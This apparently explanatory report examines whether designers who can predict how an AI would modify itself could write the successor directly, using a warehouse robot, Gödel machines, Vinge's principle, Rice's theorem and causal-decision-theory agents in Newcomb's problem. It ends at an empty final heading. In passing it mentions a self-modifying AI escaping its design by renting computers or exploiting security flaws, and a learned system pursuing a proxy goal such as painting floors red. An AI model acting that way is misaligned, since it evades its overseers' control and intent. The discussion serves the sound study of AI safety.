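# If designers can predict how an AI would modify itself, can they just write the modified AI?

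## The objection and what it means by self-modification

Self-modifying AI changes the program or parameters that determine its later behavior. Researchers are interested in it partly because a system that improved its own design could use that improvement to find the next one, and partly because a system that rewrote itself could end up pursuing something its designers never intended. Some current systems already modify themselves a little. According to *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), large language models (programs that learn from text to produce text) routinely revise their own outputs, train on data they generated, and rewrite their own scaffolding, the software around a model that passes it instructions and carries out its commands.

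There is a simple objection to building such systems, or to worrying about them. If designers know what an AI would turn itself into, they can write that version at the start. Set out as an argument:

1. Designers can predict the system that would result from the self-modification.
2. Whoever can predict that system can write it.
3. Written directly, it will do what the self-modified system would have done.

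Therefore self-modification is unnecessary.

This argument involves three systems. The *initial system* is the AI before it modifies itself. The *successor* is the system that results, whether the initial system edited its own code or built a replacement and handed over to it. The *already-modified system* is the one designers write directly to match the successor they predict.

Suppose a warehouse robot leaves the factory with a route planner that works in any building but is slow, because it searches for a path from scratch for every order. After a few days in one warehouse, the robot has a full map and replaces the planner with one made for that building, with the main routes worked out in advance and no code for ramps if the building has none. The robot with the slow planner is the initial system, and the robot with the fast one is the successor. In this example, the objection is that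 engineers who have the floor plan can write the fast planner themselves, which leaves the robot nothing to rewrite.

This is plainly good advice for a robot in a known building. How widely it applies beyond that case depends on what "predict" means in premise 1, since designers could know that the new planner will be faster without knowing its code. It also depends on whether the already-modified system would stay as written, and on how much designers know about the situations it will face.

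### Unnecessary to do, or unnecessary to study

"Unnecessary" can mean that the AI need not modify itself or that nobody need study how it would. The argument gives some support to the first claim but almost none to the second, because premise 1 presupposes the study. Someone has to work out what the initial system would do to itself before anyone can copy the result. For example, an engineer can make the robot's rewriting unnecessary by calculating which planner it would arrive at and writing that planner herself, but she has to study the robot's self-modification to do so.

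The designer could build a good planner for the building without predicting how the robot would have modified itself. But the argument would then no longer use premise 1. It would show only that engineers can sometimes build a good system by hand, which is true but has no special connection with self-modification.

A system that has no need to modify itself may still be able to. *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, an essay from an online forum, treats self-modification as a special case of running arbitrary code, in which the system runs a program that looks like itself with some changes. It could do so by renting a computer over the internet or by exploiting a security flaw. Writing the already-modified system directly prevents neither, so designers who want to know whether that system would do either still have to study self-modification.

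Published arguments reach conclusions close to both of these, but they don't rely on prediction. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, argues that self-transforming AI agents have "no natural role in recursive improvement". It identifies automating research and development as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements to AI made by AI. This is a reason to think AI need not rewrite itself, and it would hold even if nobody could predict any of the successor systems.

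Paul Christiano's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* makes the closest argument about whether to study the matter. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was answering the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had prioritized the question of how to build an agent that pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself, and very probably pursues the same goal afterwards. He imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. One such quantity is how good the world would be with a given successor in it, so this agent would judge successors as well as we could. He concludes that the problem will probably be solved on the way to human-level AI, or that people can safely delegate it to such an AI once they have one. This doesn't require designers to foresee anything about the successor, and if anything, delegation is most appealing when they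 can't. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* is a reply whose author moved significantly towards Christiano's position, but it still records a first reaction that the initial agent would probably be too difficult to create.

The case for studying self-modification in advance also doesn't depend on successors being unpredictable. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) model self-modification with agents whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents, which then build others. They worry that risk accumulates. If every modification carries an independent chance of catastrophe, even a small chance becomes large over a long series: at 1% a step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90% over ten modifications and 37% over a hundred. Christiano replies that the series would be short. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency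 more than thirteenfold, by which point the early work is obsolete, so he expects tens of important changes at most. The two sides disagree about how many steps there would be and how independent their failures would be, and correctly predicting one successor would settle neither question.

### What counts as a change to oneself

A commenter in the 2013 forum discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft said that an agent modifies itself, if only implicitly, whenever it learns something about its surroundings. Under that definition the objection would be absurd, because designers would have to write a robot that has already seen everything it will ever see. The objection therefore needs a narrower definition, which the commenters tried to find using the example of a pocket calculator.

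One commenter used Turing machines to explain why nobody would call a calculator self-modifying, even though it changes whenever someone presses a key. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a tape, a set of internal states and a fixed table of rules. For each state and each symbol on the tape, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. A calculator displaying 0.7734 is in a different state from one displaying zero, but its table is the same, so it can perform only its usual operations on the number. A game of Tetris likewise shows new blocks without changing its rules. On this account, only a change to the table counts as self-modification, and any other change is a change in memory.

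The universal Turing machine, which reads another machine's table from its tape and then behaves as that machine would, is harder to classify. The same commenter offered it as a prime example of self-modification. Another pointed out that a universal machine is itself a Turing machine, with a table that never changes. It could simulate a machine whose table changes, which would be self-modification in a deeper sense. But one can always replace the simulated machine with a simulated universal machine that simulates it, and repeat this indefinitely. The second commenter saw no obvious way to formalize the distinction.

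People who analyse real programs avoid this problem by first fixing a level of description. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) treats an assembly instruction that writes a value to a location as self-modifying if the location holds executable code, but not if it is a register holding an ordinary number. Overwriting a single byte of code can turn a "move" instruction into a "push". A companion model in *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) gives a program ordinary rules, which move it from one configuration to the next, and modifying rules, which replace one rule with another. Without the modifying rules, the program is an ordinary fixed system.

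For systems that write whole new versions of themselves, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a self-modification step as a pair of programs, in which the earlier program runs its stored operations on its own source code and outputs the source code of the later one. The changes take the form of an edit script, which is a list of patches. Each patch specifies a block of the program, a position in it, a number of symbols to remove and a string to insert there. The script is data, and a separate editor function applies it. It makes little difference to the objection whether an AI "edits itself" or "builds a replacement", because in both cases a process in the earlier program produces the later one.

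### Why a fixed interpreter can run a changing program

The puzzle about universal machines has a practical version. An interpreter is a program that reads another program as data and carries out its instructions. Suppose that at step $t$ the robot's memory holds a program $p_t$ and other data $d_t$, such as its map, and that an observation $o_t$ comes in from the sensors. A fixed interpreter $U$ computes

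$$(a_t,\; p_{t+1},\; d_{t+1}) = U(p_t,\; d_t,\; o_t),$$

that is, an action, together with the program and data for the next step. When the robot replaces its planner, $p_{t+1}$ differs from $p_t$. $U$ stays the same throughout.

If "the system" means the program $p$, then it modifies itself. If it means the interpreter $U$, with $p$ held in its memory, then it is a *fixed learner*, meaning a program whose code never changes but whose stored state, and so its behaviour, changes with experience. The actions are the same at every step under either reading. So for any self-modifying program, an interpreter with the initial program loaded into it is a fixed program that behaves in exactly the same way.

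A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. Leaving aside random choices and hardware faults, the interpreter, the initial program and the initial data together determine a single policy. The robot still follows this policy after rewriting its program, because the policy already covers what it does after the rewriting. In that sense, engineers who write the initial system have also written all its future behaviour, although they have not worked out what that behaviour is.

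This makes the objection true, but in a way that matters very little. Designers can always write a fixed program that does what the self-modifying one would have done, without predicting anything. But the fixed program contains the whole initial system, including the slow planner, and it still produces the fast planner only after the robot has mapped the building. The same rewriting takes place, except that what is rewritten is now called data instead of code. To have any content, the objection must make the stronger claim that designers can put into the system at the start what the robot would otherwise have had to find out.

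### Design time and runtime

That makes it important *when* somebody settles the program's content, and one definition of self-programming is based on this timing. Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, start from a finite set of basic actions that a system can execute. A program is a structure of such actions, and data are whatever the system cannot execute, though an item can change from one to the other. They define self-programming as the system's own production of programs. Designers supply the principles for creating these programs at design time, and the system decides the details at runtime from its experience.

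They distinguish three levels. At level one, a system composes programs from its existing basic actions. The robot, for example, would build a new planner from its commands to drive, turn and lift. At level two, the system also generates new basic actions, such as a single command for crossing the loading bay that later planners can use. At level three, it changes the principles by which it does these things. The robot would then rewrite the part of itself that builds planners. The regress stops somewhere, since some program has to control each kind of change. Thórisson and colleagues add that more levels make a system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse. For premise 1, this means prediction should get harder with each level, because at level three designers must foresee how the part that builds planners will change before they can foresee any planner it builds.

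They also exclude automatic programming, which generates executable code from a high-level specification, because the specification already contains everything the program can do. They exclude learning that only adjusts parameters as well, because it composes no program from actions. This second exclusion makes their definition too narrow for this report. A neural network's code does little more than combine its parameters, and nearly everything distinctive about its behaviour depends on their values, so a system that retrained its own network could change as thoroughly as one that rewrote its source code. Self-modification here therefore includes changes a system makes to its own parameters. A network that retrains itself can then be described as self-modifying, or its training code can be described as a fixed learner, which is another instance of the interpreter equivalence. A model that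 only revises a draft answer has not modified itself, unless the revision changes how it will behave later.

Thórisson and colleagues concede much to the objection. A system that can program itself has more ways to go wrong, and without powerful principles to guide it, they expect it to do no better than a conventional system, and quite possibly worse. Designers therefore have a reason to settle the details themselves where they can. Thórisson and colleagues still favour self-programming because they doubt that hand-written systems can cope with environments that change unpredictably.

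### What designers could write in advance

How much designers can settle at the start depends on what they know, and with the robot it is easy to vary this.

If the engineers have the floor plan, there is only one successor to write, and they can write it. The plan and the task statement together form a specification, and producing the fast planner from them is close to the automatic programming that Thórisson and colleagues set aside. In this case all three premises look reasonable, and the days the robot spent running slowly were wasted.

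Now suppose the customer owns four warehouses and will not say which one the robot is going to. The engineers cannot predict which successor the robot will need, but they know it will be one of four. So they write four planners and a switch, and the robot only has to recognise the building and set the switch. This counts as self-modification if the robot copies the chosen planner over the old one, because that overwrites executable code, but not if it changes a number that selects the planner. The difference is unimportant because the robot drives the same routes either way. The model in *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* is similar, since every rule that a modification can introduce belongs to a finite set given at the outset. The objection therefore still holds if it is amended to say that designers can write every possible successor and leave the robot only the choice among them,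 but it fails if the robot could be sent to a fifth building that they did not plan for.

In the last case the robot may go to any warehouse at all, so a longer list is not much help. If a building has 40 aisles and each may be open or blocked, there are $2^{40}$ possible layouts, about 1.1 trillion, even ignoring where the shelves are. Engineers can instead write a procedure, possibly quite a short one, that takes a map and produces a planner for it. The robot doesn't have to change its code, either. A fixed learner could keep the slow planner, store the map as data and consult it for every order, though it would run more slowly. An unknown building therefore shows that something about the robot's later behaviour has to wait until the robot is in the building, but not that the robot must rewrite its program.

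"Write the modified AI instead" can thus mean three things: write the one successor, write a list of successors with a switch to choose between them, or write a procedure that produces them. Only the first is what the objection seemed to mean at first. The third describes the initial system that designers were supposed to be able to do without, such as a robot that maps a building, makes a planner for it and then runs that planner. Premise 1 fails for the particular planner because nobody can predict it without the map. The engineers may still be able to predict something about every planner the procedure could produce, for instance that none of them will send the robot through a wall.

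## What kind of prediction is enough to write the successor

The engineers' prediction that no planner will send the robot through a wall may be correct and useful, but they can't write a planner from it. So premise 2, that whoever can predict the successor can write it, is true only for some predictions.

| What designers predict | Example from the warehouse | What they can write from it |
|---|---|---|
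| The successor's code | The text of the fast planner | The successor |
| Its behaviour in given situations | From the loading bay to shelf 12 it will take aisle 3 | A list of those answers |
| A general property | It will be faster than the slow planner | A requirement that many programs would meet |

A predicted program would be good enough if it had the same policy as the successor and ran about as fast, even if its code differed.

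A prediction of the successor's behaviour is enough to write it only when the prediction covers every situation, and then it amounts to a prediction of the code. A warehouse with 500 locations has 249,500 ordered pairs of different locations. Engineers who knew the fast planner's route for every pair could store the routes in a table and ship that. But the table would not cover a blocked aisle, or two robots meeting, unless the engineers had predicted those cases too. If they had a method for working out the route under any obstruction, the method would itself be a program that did the successor's job.

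If designers can predict only a general property of the successor, they have a requirement and still have to find a program that meets it. This is easy for shortest routes through a known building, because textbooks contain the algorithms, but it can also take decades. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that a chess programmer needs more than a definition of checkmate. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized player that searches the tree of possible continuations and works backwards from the results, but the full tree is far too large to build. IBM's Deep Blue did not win a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1996.

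### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Someone watching Deep Blue play an amateur can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win but can hardly predict its next move. Yudkowsky generalizes this in *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. He writes that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in each position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by copying it. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who found that he could not write a convincing story about a human of greatly amplified intelligence. Fallenstein and Soares apply it to self-modification in the abstract printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They argue that a self-improving agent has to reason abstractly about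 its smarter successors, since an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are.

Well-calibrated probabilities for a successor's behaviour are not enough to write the successor. Suppose you can't predict Deep Blue's exact move, but you can give each legal move a well-calibrated probability, so that moves you rate at 5% occur 5% of the time. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move from Deep Blue is probably better than any you saw, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Designers who turned their best forecast of a successor's behaviour into a program would likewise get the equivalent of RandomBlue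 rather than the successor.

Still, Vinge's principle does not answer the objection as it stands, because the principle limits what designers can know about a program's actions, and the objection requires them to know only its code. Deep Blue's programmers wrote a better chess player than themselves. According to *Vingean reflection*, an article on the same subject, they ran it on the abstract but well-justified belief that it was trying to win, without knowing what it would play against Kasparov. Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler case, in which a ball enters a box through one chute, passes through a very complicated machine, and leaves through one of two other chutes. A person may know exactly which machine is in the box and still be unable to tell where the ball will come out, because working it out would take too long.

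The principle is a problem for the objection when the action to be predicted is the initial system's choice of a successor. If engineers could always name the design the system would choose, they would be as good at designing AI as it is, so they can't always do this when the system is the better designer. They can expect to predict the rewriting when they are the better designers, as they probably are with a robot that swaps a general planner for a standard fast one. They can also predict it when everyone already knows the best design. Arbital makes a similar exception for very simple, closed domains, such as noughts and crosses, where people may know the optimal play. In a long series of modifications, engineers may be able to predict the first few but not the later ones, which better designers make.

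Some of the appeal of premise 2 may come from an assumption in decision theory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that classical Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. For such an agent, knowing that its future self will be rational is the same as knowing the optimal policy that its future self will follow. The three rows of the table would then be equivalent, and designers could go straight from "it will choose the best planner" to the planner. Real designers can't, and Fallenstein and Soares criticize expected utility maximization, the standard model of rational agents, for not reflecting this.

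### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-modifying system that must prove a rewrite useful before making it. This is a good test of premise 2, because every modification comes with a prediction as certain as the machine's axioms.

The designers supply an initial program, $p(1)$. One part of it is a problem solver, possibly a mediocre one, that deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher. They also supply a utility function, typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

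$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $t$ the present time step, $T$ the last one and $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$. The expectation is over a distribution $\mu$, possibly unknown, from a set that reflects what the designers know about how the environment responds. Finally, they write axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program itself, the environment and the utility function. The machine then works as follows:

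1. The proof searcher runs small programs that generate proofs, and gives more time to those with a higher initial probability. These programs can also write a candidate rewrite into memory, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.
2. When one of them calls for a check, the machine tests whether the last theorem it proved has the form

$$U_1(t_1) > U_0(t_1).$$

3. If the theorem has this form and there is enough time left before $t_1$, the machine sets the switch bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. That program may rewrite nearly everything, including the problem solver and the proof searcher.

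Here $U_1(t_1)$ is the value of $u$ at time $t_1$ if one particular bit in memory, the switch bit, is 1, and $U_0(t_1)$ is its value if that bit is 0 and everything else is the same. The left side is therefore the utility of making the rewrite, and the right side is the utility of leaving the program as it is. Leaving it as it is includes continuing the search, so the right side already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's theorem that, given the axioms and the utility function, each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine does better by switching now than by waiting for an alternative.

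The proof doesn't need to calculate either utility. In Schmidhuber's example, a rewrite makes a subroutine of the proof searcher run twice as fast. It may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worth the negligible time it takes, whatever the exact gain.

The order of events matters most for the objection, because the theorem is about a *switchprog* that is already in memory. Before the machine starts, designers can know that any rewrite it makes will raise expected utility, assuming that the axioms are true and consistent. They can predict this general property without knowing what the rewrite will be, or even whether there will be one. Schmidhuber says that people usually don't know in advance whether a given problem solver can be changed in a provably good way. Finding out has traditionally taken human research, which he proposes to hand to the machine.

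The machine's observations also affect what it can prove. One of its instructions produces a time-stamped theorem stating the current contents of part of its memory, including inputs from outside. The same proof-generating program can therefore yield different proofs at different times. A warehouse robot built this way might prove that it should delete its code for ramps, partly from the fact that its map shows no ramps. Engineers without the map could prove only that the code is useless if there are no ramps.

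Later versions of the Gödel machine have the same gap between judging a rewrite and finding one. Hein and Condat (2018), in *Can Machines Design?*, adapt the machine to engineering design and add a second utility function, which by default returns 1 if a rewrite satisfies the target theorem and 0 otherwise. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical certificate and separate the process that proposes changes from the one that confirms them. For a fixed utility function, the accepted versions very probably never get worse, but the method doesn't guarantee finding an improvement. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as using benchmark tests instead of proofs. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) studies how to score code edits before anyone runs them, which makes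 the prediction earlier but still requires an edit to score.

General properties are still useful, because one proof can cover successors that nobody has seen. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a self-modifying system should accept only modifications that come with proofs. Designers could then prove things about the system as a whole, even though the meaning of its programs may change while they run. Under such a rule, the robot's engineers could let it build any planner that came with a proof that it avoids walls.

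Even a general property can be hard to establish. Deep Blue's programmers could say that it would aim to win because they had written the criterion by which it chose moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on whether anyone can predict what advanced AI will do, point out that a trained system has no written criterion to read. In their example, a robot has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth. It may have learned to solve labyrinths, or it may have learned to favour red ground, in which case it might start painting the floor once it has red paint.

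Schmidhuber also gives a case in which the objection is right. Suppose the initial problem solver is AIXI(*t*,*l*), Marcus Hutter's very general method, which has to examine all proofs up to some length $L$ before it does anything. This takes time proportional to $L \cdot 2^L$. Suppose also that the environment rewards only repeated presses of a lever. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should abandon its preparations and press the lever. An engineer who knew this much about the environment could see that too, and would write a program that presses the lever.

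### Running the initial system to find out

Designers can learn the successor's code without any insight by running the initial system until it has rewritten itself and then copying the new code from its memory. Schmidhuber remarks that running a program is sometimes, though not always, the fastest way to determine its output. Designers who do this have still used self-modification, but in the laboratory instead of the warehouse.

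This can be well worth doing. The engineers can inspect the new planner before any robot uses it, and install it in a thousand robots only if it is good. None of those robots needs the ability to rewrite its planner. So the objection is still useful as advice about what to release, but it no longer shows that self-modification was unnecessary.

A laboratory run can also produce a different successor. Soares and Fallenstein recount an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. A search on a simulated board would not have found this if the simulation had included only the features that seemed relevant. To find out what a system will become in a given environment, designers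 have to reproduce everything there that affects the result, and they may not know what that includes.

Simulating the program by hand doesn't solve the problem either. A reader of Arbital's article objected that people could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its computations on paper. In principle they could, but they would then be running Deep Blue themselves, only very slowly. If a program examines a hundred million positions in a second, a person who checks one position a second needs more than three years to catch up. The reader accepted that people can't predict a chess program's moves when their time is limited, as designers' time always is.

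A run can take an enormous amount of time. Schmidhuber's proof searcher might initially assign probability $K^{-l}$ to a proof-generating program of $l$ instructions, each chosen from $K$ possible ones. The time the searcher takes to succeed with that program is roughly the program's own running time divided by this probability. With ten possible instructions and a program twenty instructions long, the running time is multiplied by $10^{20}$. If the program takes a thousand steps and the computer performs a billion steps a second, the search takes about three million years.

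A mathematician who already knew the theorem could add it to the axioms. Schmidhuber ends by asking which generally useful theorems designers should add so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. This is a modest form of what the objection recommends, because designers can write in what they know at the start even if they can't predict the whole successor.

### What Rice's theorem and irreducibility rule out

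People who try to answer the objection by proving that prediction is impossible usually cite Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do.

For any program $M$, we can write a robot controller that runs $M$ in the background, one step at a time, and drives safely unless $M$ finishes, in which case it steers into a wall. This controller hits a wall if and only if $M$ halts. No algorithm can tell for every $M$ whether it halts, so none can tell for every controller whether it will hit a wall. The same argument applies to self-modification if the controller rewrites itself when $M$ finishes. Even if we can see that a program contains an instruction to overwrite its planner, no general method can tell whether the program will ever carry it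 out.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but designers need to predict only one system, which they wrote. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that, by the same argument, no general method can recognise which programs behave like calculators, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They do think the result shifts the burden of proof to developers, because a highly intelligent system can plausibly run any program. The developers then have to show that the system's harmful behaviour doesn't depend on running arbitrary programs.

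Schmidhuber gives another reason not to make too much of Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns functions over infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. If that lifetime is fixed, designers could in principle run every case, but this doesn't help much in practice, since even 300 yes-or-no sensor readings have $2^{300}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{90}$. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) adds that Rice's theorem is usually stated for properties of single programs. Whether a proposed modification is acceptable depends on how it relates to the present agent, so the paper uses constructions made for that relation.

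A process is computationally irreducible if no method can get its result in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. If the process by which the initial system produces its successor is irreducible, designers can't learn what the successor will be without doing the equivalent of running the system. But someone has to show that a particular system's process is irreducible, and many systems are at least partly reducible.

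Suppose a robot's controller begins with the rule "if the battery is below 5%, drive to the charger" and otherwise calls a decision function that nobody understands. Anyone who reads the first rule knows what the robot will do at 4%, without running anything. The engineers know where the robot will go even if following a fixed rule counts as a reflex and not a decision. Defining decisions that way only makes "nobody can predict its decisions" true by definition. A more serious limit is that reading the first rule is enough only if the controller hasn't rewritten it, so with a self-modifying system the engineers also need reason to think the rule will survive.

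Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for a stronger claim, that no simple algorithm can predict whether an intelligent system's actions would be safe. They assume that no such system can know the result of its own deliberation for certain before it deliberates. If the algorithm existed, the system could run it on itself and cut its deliberation short. They admit that they can't derive the assumption from first principles, and the battery rule suggests that it doesn't hold for everything a system decides. They also allow that an outsider who knew enough about a person's brain could predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille, but only with much more computation than the choice itself takes. That kind of prediction would be of little use to designers, since running the system would take less computation.

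### Choosing the whole successor once

Instead of predicting the successor themselves, designers could leave the choice to the initial system. The forum post *Naive Decision Theory* proposes that the AI decide only once which program of at most $X$ bytes to become. For each candidate, the AI estimates how good the universe will be at some distant time, say ten billion years from now, and it picks the program with the highest estimate. The chosen program may modify itself again, but the estimate is supposed to account for that. In a later comment, the proposer imagines giving the AI a year in which it may only think about its new code, then switching it off for ten minutes while the new program loads.

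If this worked, the AI would put the objection into practice by settling every later modification with one prediction. But it has too many candidate programs to simulate one by one. There are $256^{1000}$ strings of exactly 1,000 bytes, or about $10^{2408}$, and a thousand bytes is a very short program. The proposer accepts that the AI would need a way to predict what a program will do without simulating it or even fully specifying it, and calls this the hard part.

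One commenter thought "hard" was an understatement, because if the system modifies itself more than once, the resources needed grow at least exponentially, reaching "planet-eating sizes" before the AI has done anything useful. With only 1,000 candidates at each step, ten modifications give $10^{30}$ possible sequences. The proposer had suggested working backwards from the end of time to avoid infinite recursion. This could also save work where different sequences lead to the same situation, but the value of a successor depends on the state of the world when it takes over, and there are many possible states. The AI could save effort by ignoring later modifications, but the commenter asked how anyone could then claim that it had chosen the best program.

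Another commenter agreed that an AI able to do this would turn itself into a stable and effective maximizer of its original utility function, but objected that the strategy is computationally impossible and, perhaps more importantly, hard to approximate well. A third compared the strategy to an earlier idea, an AI that takes only one action, and thought the difficulty in both cases was assigning expected utilities to the options.

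The Gödel machine needs much less foresight, because it can make a small change now and leave the rest for later. Schmidhuber imagines one controlling an agent that has an empty fridge at 8:00 in the evening, when the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket in detail, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, and it can work out the route and the next day's plans afterwards. He expects limited rewrites like this to be easier to justify than total ones. At 8:00 the machine has not yet chosen a complete successor, so its designers have none to copy.

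## A predictable case: an agent that would change its decision theory

Anyone can work out by hand how one kind of agent would modify itself, and much of what its successor would do. Premises 1 and 2 are about as secure for this agent as they ever get, but a copy of the predicted successor is still the wrong program to write.

The agent follows *causal decision theory* (CDT), a rule for choosing actions by their consequences. To evaluate an action, the agent holds fixed everything that happened beforehand, supposes that it takes the action, and works out what would follow. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the formula

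$$E[U \mid a] = \sum_{o} U(o)\, P(a \,\square\!\!\rightarrow o).$$

Here $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes, $U(o)$ is the value of an outcome to the agent, and $P(a \,\square\!\!\rightarrow o)$ is the probability that $o$ would happen if the agent did $a$. The main traditional rival, *evidential decision theory*, uses the ordinary conditional probability $P(o \mid a)$, which is the probability the agent would give to $o$ on learning that it had done $a$. The two differ when an action is a sign of something it doesn't cause. In Arbital's example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, so petting a cat is evidence that you already have the parasite, even though this cat is healthy and can't infect you. An evidential reasoner therefore doesn't pet the cat, while a causal reasoner does.

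In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

A CDT agent takes both boxes. If it thinks box B is full with probability *p*, it expects *p* × $1,000,000 from taking box B alone and $1,000 more from taking both, whatever *p* is. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that takes only box B gets $1,000,000.

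Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. In a passage quoted by Arbital, the philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, imagines Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Joyce argues that Rachel can wish she were the type to refuse without thinking that refusing is right, because she envies the options Irene had. The objection doesn't depend on who is right, because both sides can agree about what a CDT agent would do to itself if it got the chance early enough.

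### Rewriting before the scan

Suppose the agent can rewrite its program at 7:00, the predictor scans the program at 8:00, and the agent chooses its boxes at noon. The rewrite comes before the scan, so it can affect what the predictor finds. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, an agent that rewrites itself to take only box B expects *q* × $1,000,000. An agent that leaves itself alone will take both boxes, and expects (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Rewriting is better whenever *q* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance. With a perfect predictor, rewriting gains $999,000.

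The agent needs some way to bind itself, because a firm intention to leave box A behind would not be enough. At noon box B is already full or empty, so an unmodified CDT agent would redo its calculation and take both boxes, and the predictor would know this at 8:00. In Arbital's example, the agent pays $100 for an assistant who threatens to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. If it unexpectedly got the chance later, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. The agent could bind itself for less by rewriting itself, which would remove the calculation that leads it to take both boxes.

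The same thing can happen without a predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, a CDT agent expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The copy does too, and each gets 1. But if the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it turns itself into a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and each will then get 2.

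Real AI systems may also face situations like Newcomb's problem, since premise 1 makes the designers themselves predictors. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate whenever they predict cooperation, an agent that cooperates averages 1.8 and one that defects averages 1.2. A CDT agent would still defect, because the programmers have already made their prediction by the time it chooses.

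### Rewriting after the scan

Now suppose the scan happens at 6:00 instead, an hour before the agent can rewrite itself. The predictor is just as accurate. It can work out from the 6:00 program how the agent will rewrite itself at 7:00, and from that what the agent will do at noon.

At 7:00 the agent considers adding an exception to its new program: "if the scan came before 7:00, take both boxes". Nothing it does now can affect the earlier scan, and it calculates that the exception gains $1,000 whether box B is full or empty, so it adds the exception. The predictor foresaw this at 6:00 and left box B empty. At noon the rewritten agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

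The predictor knows about the coming rewrite, so an agent that made itself a plain one-boxer (a program that always takes only box B) would find the box full. A CDT agent doesn't count this as a reason to leave out the exception, because its choice at 7:00 can't affect what the predictor concluded from a scan at 6:00. An agent that treated its choice as settling that conclusion would have taken one box from the beginning. The CDT agent would reason the same way if the predictor waited until 9:00 to fill the box but used only information from 6:00.

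| Program | Scan at 6:00 | Scan at 8:00 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent that cannot rewrite itself | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7:00 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxer that designers write before 6:00 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A CDT agent would turn itself into a program called *Son-of-CDT*. Arbital describes this program as using logical decision theory for correlations that arose after 7:00 and CDT for those that arose before. *Logical decision theory* is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it controlled the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that output matters, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. Son-of-CDT would therefore cooperate with a clone made after 7:00 but defect against one made at 6:00, even though the earlier clone rewrites itself into the same program.

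The successor also depends on what the agent expects to know at noon, because the exception is useful only if the agent can tell when the scan happened. Suppose it knows that it won't be able to tell, and at 7:00 it gives probability *r* to a scan at 8:00. Making itself a plain one-boxer then gains *r* × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000 compared with taking both, so it is worth doing if *r* is more than 0.1%. A predictor that scanned the agent at 6:00 would foresee this too, and would fill the box. The agent would get $1,000,000 from either scan because it wouldn't know at noon which one had happened. So designers who want to predict the successor must know what the agent will be able to find out, as well as how it makes decisions.

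### What the designers should write

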